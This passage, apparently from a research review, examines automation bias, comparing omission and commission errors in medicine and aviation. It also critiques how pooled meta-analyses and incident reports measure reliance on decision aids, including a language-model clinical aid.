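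These results measure how often software creates an opportunity for an omission error once someone enters a dangerous order. They can't be converted into an error count without knowing how often doctors enter such orders or notice the danger themselves. They may also exaggerate the danger in some hospitals. One participant's hospital guides doctors to the right antibiotic dose through a menu, but this earned no credit because the test required ordering the drug by name.

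Systems that gave more appropriate warnings also tended to give more excessive ones (a rank correlation of 0.56). This is notable because the two categories are shares of the same total, which would tend to make the correlation negative. The result fits the trade-off between misses and false alarms described in the theory section.

Hospitals with the same software often had quite different scores. Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025) also found this in *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems*, although their results also come from ePRaSE tests in 45 hospital trusts and may overlap with Heed's. A doctor who moves to a hospital with familiar software could therefore wrongly assume that it will catch the same dangers.

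Health Tech Digital's *ePRaSE recognised in latest HSSIB investigation as key tool* reports that 107 organizations completed the most recent round of the test, and that there are early signs of improvement among those that have repeated it.

### Why doctors override alerts that students obeyed

Doctors on hospital wards override most drug alerts, whereas the medical students in the prescribing experiment followed most false ones. An override rate covers both correct and false alerts, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the commission rate, which makes the two findings easier to reconcile.

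Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are correct and doctors override 90. If they accept exactly the 10 correct alerts, they make no errors. If they accept 10 at random, on average they follow 9 false alerts and override 9 correct ones. The override rate is 90% in both cases, so auditors must judge whether each override was appropriate to learn anything about errors.

Doctors probably follow a smaller share of false alerts than the students did, partly because they see alerts every day. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites evidence that people accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Many alerts on wards also warn of a real but minor risk that the doctor has already considered.

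Timing may also matter. A drug alert typically conflicts with a decision the doctor has just made, while the students were working from a list of drugs that someone else had requested. An ECG reading is often on the page before the doctor has formed an opinion. This difference, and the fact that most readings of atrial fibrillation are right, could explain why doctors who dismiss drug alerts still accept a substantial share of false ECG readings.

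### Harmful advice from a language model

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a decision aid used in 16 Kenyan clinics during 2024. Clinicians could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o, now an old model, and receive feedback on the diagnosis and treatment. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found harmful recommendations in 115. The clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of those cases and partly adopted it in 42, or 58% combined. They had acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

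Clinicians probably adopted bad advice more often than good advice because they tended to keep their original plans. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, they found many in which the model's advice supported a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. In 62% of all the consultations, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the model.

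The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model misled clinicians. A better estimate would count only harmful advice that differed from the clinician's first plan. The figure also combines omission and commission errors. In about a third of the harmful responses, the model had left out a critical possible diagnosis, and a clinician who accepted such a response may have missed a disease rather than treated one the patient didn't have.

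The aid may still have been useful overall. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared visits with and without a later version of the aid, 39,849 in all, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when it was used. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that a subsequent trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. Neither result shows how many of the remaining errors the aid caused.

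### What incident reports count

In aviation, much of the evidence comes from a NASA database of voluntary, confidential reports by flight crews and air traffic controllers. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) summarizes Jones and Endsley's 1996 analysis of 143 incidents in the database where people had lost track of what was happening. The most common problem was that people failed to monitor, usually because another task had distracted them. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that people miss silent failures when other work competes for their attention.

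But a failure to monitor is an omission error only if an aid should have flagged the problem, and Jones and Endsley did not limit their analysis to such cases. They listed over-reliance on automation as a separate, less common reason for failing to monitor.

Other aviation analyses use categories that don't match omission and commission errors. *Flight Deck Automation* (1994) sorted reports into automation failures, programming errors, distraction caused by programming, and mismanagement or confusion. A crew that enters the wrong destination has made a programming error, but this is neither an omission nor a commission error, because the automation has not missed a problem or given wrong advice. The Flight Safety Foundation found that poor interaction with automatic flight systems contributed to 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. The problem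 is therefore important, but the 20% figure does not separate the two errors or account for flights that went well under the same conditions.

Reports about AI-enabled medical devices have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events reported to the US regulator: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These categories don't show whether a user followed bad advice from the device or missed a problem it didn't flag.

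Many reports lack the detail needed to reclassify them. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) lists 108 of 429 reports as cases where AI might have played a part, and another 148 as containing too little information to tell.

### Why missed problems stay hidden

A commission error usually leaves a trace, such as a prescription for a disease the patient doesn't have, while an omission error may leave only a normal-looking record. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years because software had reported a normal rhythm. If one of them had suffered a stroke, the doctors treating it would have had little reason to suspect that an old ECG had been misread.

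This difference can make the less common type of error appear more common. Suppose a hospital's staff make 200 omission errors and 100 commission errors in a year. They discover 10% of the omissions and 60% of the commissions, and report a quarter of the errors they discover. The hospital's records will show 5 omission errors and 15 commission errors, although omissions were twice as common.

Even discovered errors may go unreported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons, including staff not realizing that a device contributed to the harm. They are probably less likely to realize this when the device contributed only because it gave no alert. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by England's national health safety investigator, HSSIB, found that formal reporting does not reliably capture problems with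 prescribing systems and that hospitals depend on informal networks to share them.

The bias is stronger in some fields than in others. In a cockpit, a missed problem often becomes apparent within minutes, when the aircraft leaves its assigned altitude or a controller calls. This may be one reason why failures to monitor are so prominent in aviation reports, while the medical studies mostly cover wrong readings and harmful advice. This difference is therefore not good evidence that pilots are more prone to omission errors than doctors are.

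Researchers can reduce the bias by checking a random sample of the cases that the aid did not flag. In the hospital where cardiologists reread every ECG, a random sample of 1,000 ECGs that the aid had not read as atrial fibrillation would have contained about 13 cases it had missed. Researchers would need a sample of several thousand to estimate reasonably precisely how many of the missed cases the doctors caught.

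Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, used a more thorough method than rereading records, which cannot uncover a disease that left no sign in them. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a language model's feedback. On-site physicians then evaluated the same patients, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This design can reveal an illness that both the health worker and the model missed, and the first draft shows whether the health worker had missed it before seeing the feedback.

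## What pooled reviews can and cannot show

Most experiments on omission and commission errors are small, and hospital or cockpit records rarely reveal the problems an aid missed. A review collects the research on a question, and a meta-analysis can give a firmer answer by merging the numbers from several studies into one estimate. But the merged numbers usually cover only one of the two errors or mix both with other mistakes.

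### Where the 26% figure comes from

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a review of automation bias in 2012. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the review at length. In it, Goddard narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies, about 40% of them from health care and most of the rest from aviation.

Only four studies, all from health care, were similar enough to pool. In three of them (Hillson 1995, Tsai 2003 and Southern 2009), participants read ECGs with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth (Sowan 2006), nurses looked for errors in children's continuous drug infusions, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

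| Study | Control | Wrong with the aid | Wrong in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | Same ECGs, no computer report | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | ECGs, no computer interpretation | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Southern | ECGs, no computer interpretation | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan | Handwritten orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Total | | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

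Wrong decisions were 1.26 times as common with the aid as in the control (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), a relative increase of 26%. This does not mean that people followed 26% of the wrong advice or that the error rate rose by 26 percentage points. In the raw totals, the error rate was about 12 percentage points higher with the aid. Rosbach and colleagues still cite the 26% figure in their 2026 pathology paper, though they credit it to a later review.

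Goddard describes the pooled errors as commission errors. That description fits the ECG studies, at least if errors are classified by what the aid displayed, but it doesn't fit Sowan's study, in which nurses failed to notice a problem. That study's comparison condition, handwritten orders, was also not quite a no-aid control. Recalculating from the other three studies still gives 1.26, so the figure is best read as a result about wrong ECG interpretations.

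The pooled estimate is probably too low as a measure of how often people copied the software's mistake. Tsai's error rates match those of the trial with internal medicine residents in the previous section, and that trial counted every wrong reading, whether or not it agreed with the software. The effect on treatment could also be larger than the effect on reading. In Southern's study, 17 of 56 residents who saw the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who didn't see it.

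The confidence interval also warrants some caution because the pooling method treats every decision as independent. Tsai's 360 readings came from 30 doctors, and Southern's residents apparently made two decisions each.

A bigger difficulty is that a ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Hillson's control group was wrong 70% of the time, so the ratio in that study could not have exceeded 1.43 even if everyone with the aid had been wrong. Yet that study carries 43% of the weight in the pool, more than any other. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the ratios show an increase of 59% for omission errors and nearly 770% for commission errors, although the commission error rate rose by only about twice as many percentage points as the omission error rate.

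Goddard also reports a measure that avoids some of this, the share of cases in which a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one after using the aid. In four studies it ranged from 6% to 11% of all cases, including those where the first answer was already wrong. In one of the four, by Westbrook, clinicians got 29% of answers right before using the system and 50% afterwards, and 7% of answers went from right to wrong. The clinicians lost nearly a quarter of their original right answers (7 ÷ 29) but gained four new right answers for each one lost.

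Reviews can also pass on mistakes. According to Goddard, pilots in a 1997 study by Mosier and colleagues made 55% omission errors and no commission errors, the opposite of Skitka's results with students. In the group's 1998 paper, pilots also missed 55% of failures, but all of them obeyed the false fire message. The matching 55% suggests that the two publications describe the same experiment. If so, the report of no commission errors must be wrong, because the pilots explained shutting down the engine with false memories of a fire.

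The thesis has a similar problem with computer-aided detection. It pairs commission errors with sensitivity (the share of real problems found) and omission errors with specificity (the share of normal cases passed as normal). The pairing should be reversed, because a missed cancer lowers sensitivity and an unnecessary recall lowers specificity.

### Multitasking and the difficulty of checking

In a later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) examined whether automation bias occurs only when people have several things to do at once. Human-factors researchers mostly believed that it did. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, for instance, ties complacency to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention. Lyell and Coiera included 40 of the 890 papers they found, and only six of the 40 were from health care.

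Lyell and Coiera rated the tasks in these studies by verification complexity, meaning how complex it is to confirm that the automation is working correctly. Comparing a gauge with its red zone is a simple check, while confirming a diagnosis may require weighing several findings. Lyell and Coiera found that bias occurred even in single tasks, mostly in diagnostic tasks that were complex to verify. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarize the conclusion as bias being linked to cognitive load rather than to multitasking itself.

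It is plausible that people make more errors when an aid's advice is harder to check. The maze experiments support this, because people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made checking easier. The prescribing experiment gives less support, since longer drug lists raised neither omission nor commission errors. Nobody varied verification complexity across the 40 studies as a set. The ratings compare different tasks, and tasks that are hard to check differ from easily checked ones in other ways.

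Busy monitoring and single-task diagnosis also differ in the type of error they tend to produce. A monitoring aid often fails by giving no alarm, which can lead to omission errors, whereas a diagnostic aid usually fails by giving a wrong answer, which can lead to commission errors. Comparing the two settings therefore partly compares the two types of error, and six health care studies are too few to separate the effect of the setting from that of the error type.

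Lyell and Coiera warn that few of the studies in their review compared errors against a control. This limits the review more than its size does. We know that students in the prescribing experiment missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs even without software only because that experiment included a control.

### Pooled accuracy and pooled responses to wrong advice

Some meta-analyses pool overall performance, which can show whether an aid helps. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They estimated that an aid improves performance once it is right about 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between the benefit and the aid's hit rate, false-alarm rate or positive predictive value, so the pooled results couldn't show whether misses or false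 alarms did more harm.

Even the 65% threshold is hard to apply. The agency's tool for predicting conflicts between aircraft met it when every correct decision not to alert counted as a right answer, but fell below it when none of them counted.

The newer medical meta-analyses have the same limitation. *Enhanced fracture detection on radiographs with AI assistance for clinicians*, by Qin, Ding and colleagues, pools studies of diagnostic accuracy published up to October 2025. Pooled accuracy can rise even as omission errors increase. Suppose an aid flags 90 of 100 fractures. Unaided doctors find 74 of those 90 and 6 of the 10 the aid doesn't flag, while doctors with the aid find 86 and 4. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, but the conditional omission rate, the share of unflagged fractures that doctors also miss, rises from 40% to 60%.

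Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that documentation was better when clinicians worked with a language model, but factual error rates were roughly 26% to 36%. A factual error in a note could come from accepting false model output or from the clinician's own mistake. They recommend that future trials share a core set of outcomes and prioritize safety and errors.

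Other meta-analyses cover only cases where the aid was wrong. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster, pools five studies and reports an odds ratio of 4.89 for following wrong AI recommendations (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18).

That number can't be compared directly with 1.26 because the two are on different scales. An odds ratio compares errors per correct decision, and on that scale the raw totals behind the 26% figure give about 1.6. The comparison groups may also differ. The poster's odds ratio of 15.57 for inexperienced radiologists comes from comparing wrong suggestions with right ones in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. If they would have classified 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the odds ratio for wrong suggestions against no aid would be about 6. The poster doesn't separate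 false alarms from missed findings.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent pool, has better baselines. It reanalyzed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. People who had the right answer gave in 20% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and people who had the wrong answer kept it 66% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted them.

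The aid wrongly contradicted people in 13% of cases and rightly contradicted them in 21%. Per thousand cases, people abandoned about 26 right answers and kept about 139 wrong ones despite correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls the second group under-reliance, which is neither an omission nor a commission error. The first group includes commission errors but is not limited to them, because both a false "cancer" and a false "healthy" count as wrong advice.

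Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time, because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. A study without a control would have attributed errors like these to the AI's influence.

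Schuler's 2024 meta-analysis, covered in the theory section, separates responses to alerts from responses to silence. But it relates these responses to the aid's predictive values and doesn't estimate how often each type of error occurs.

### The experiments that measured both errors

Nine of the experiments in the earlier sections give figures for both omission and commission errors. The table shows the error rate without an aid in parentheses where that rate is available.

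| Experiment | Participants | Opportunities per person: omission / commission | Omission rate | Commission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task, Skitka | About 40 students with the aid | 6 / 6 | 41% (3%) | 65% |
| Flight crews, Skitka | 96 crews of one or two students | 6 / 6 | 31% | 54% |
| Airline flights, Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | Several / 1 | 55% | 100% |
| Gauge monitoring, Dixon and colleagues | Students, a separate group for each error | 32 / 32 | 5% (roughly 6–7%) | 35% (roughly 6–7%) |
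| AutoCAMS, Bahner and colleagues | About 10 students for the omission rate, 23 for the commission rate | First missed fault / 1 | 80% | 74% |
| Prescribing, Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | Up to 3 / up to 3 | 78% (49%) | 64% (7%) |
| Mammograms, Alberdi and colleagues | 20 readers | 9 / 12 | 79% (54%) | 8% (13%) |
| Mammograms, Chen's group | 10 readers | 14 / normal films with marks | 61% (29%) | 61% (79%) |
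| Chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | 4 / 8 | 33% (3%) | 86% (51%) |

A simple average of these rates gives almost any answer, depending on which experiments go into it:

| Experiments averaged | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, conditional rate | 51% | 61% |
| Three flight experiments, conditional rate | 42% | 73% |
| Prescribing and three imaging experiments, conditional rate | 63% | 55% |
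| The same four, excess rate | 29 points | 17 points |
| The same without Chen's group, excess rate | 28 points | 29 points |

The last two rows differ by a single experiment with ten readers. Weighting by sample size would not fix this, because the experiments' results on commission errors differ for reasons unrelated to it, such as how reliable the aid's alerts had been.

The spread of results is more informative than the averages. The excess omission rate was between 25 and 32 points in the prescribing experiment and the three imaging experiments, and 38 points in Skitka's flight task. The excess commission rate in the prescribing and imaging experiments ranged from −18 to +57 points. Dixon and colleagues' students were an exception, with no excess omissions, but they knew that their aid was prone to misses. The similarity of the other five omission results across such different tasks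 could be partly luck. Still, an average describes the omission results tolerably well, whereas no single experiment had an excess commission rate close to the average.

#### Mixing domains

Averages are more misleading when the omission and commission rates come from different fields, because the reviewer is then comparing tasks as much as errors. Suppose a reviewer takes omission rates from the AutoCAMS and prescribing experiments (79% on average) and commission rates from the imaging experiments (52%). Omission errors appear more common by 27 percentage points. If another reviewer takes omission rates from the flight experiments (42%) and commission rates from the AutoCAMS and prescribing experiments (69%), commission errors appear more common by the same margin.

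The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that people make both omission and commission errors, but that evidence comes from non-AI systems in settings such as aviation and monitoring. Studies of AI advice mostly measure how people respond to an answer on the screen. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, lists six ways clinicians interact with such systems. Five concern what the AI displays, and only the sixth concerns clinicians who treat a low risk score or the absence of an alert as reassurance.

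The results of a pooled review also depend on who took part in the studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. Counting studies this way ignores their size, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Still, adding ten more experiments with online workers to a review would make automation bias look more common, even if experts behaved no differently.

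### What a sound comparison needs

Studies comparing the two errors should test the same people on both, so that they don't compare a careful group with a careless one. They should also put the aid's two types of failure in separate cases. Lyell and colleagues tested every student on both errors, but each danger the aid missed came with a false alert about another drug, so it's unclear whether the alert distracted students from the danger. Only studies of an aid's first failure need separate groups, because each person can experience just one first failure. Researchers then have to randomly assign which type each person meets first.

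Most of the existing experiments fall shortest on matching the difficulty of two kinds of case: those where the aid misses a problem and those where it raises a false alarm. In the prescribing experiment and all three imaging experiments, the unaided error rates for the two kinds differ by at least 40 percentage points. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the dangerous drugs were far harder to judge than the safe ones. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the cancers the aid missed were far easier to judge than the normal images it falsely flagged. Researchers could fix this by first testing a large set of cases on people without an aid, then choosing missed problems and false alarms with similar error rates, perhaps 20% for each.

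Matching severity is harder because the two errors usually have different consequences. Overlooking an overdose is worse than needlessly withholding a painkiller, so people reasonably take more care to avoid it. An experiment can use points or payments to penalize both errors equally. The result is useful for showing which error a person leans toward when the stakes are equal, but it doesn't predict what they would do in a hospital.

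Each kind of error also needs its own control on the same cases, and for commission errors the control should count the particular wrong answer that the aid gave. Studies need many more opportunities for error than usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 45% and 55%, a study needs about 390 opportunities for each kind of error, even if every decision is independent. With six of each per person, that means 65 people. A study of first failures would need about 780 people.

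Finally, results should appear both per opportunity and per case, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes. Per opportunity, they overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. They followed the other 61% of the wrong advice (the conditional rate), which amounts to 153 errors per thousand trials. If they had followed wrong advice at the same rate but the AI had been wrong in 5% of trials, there would have been about 31 such errors per thousand.
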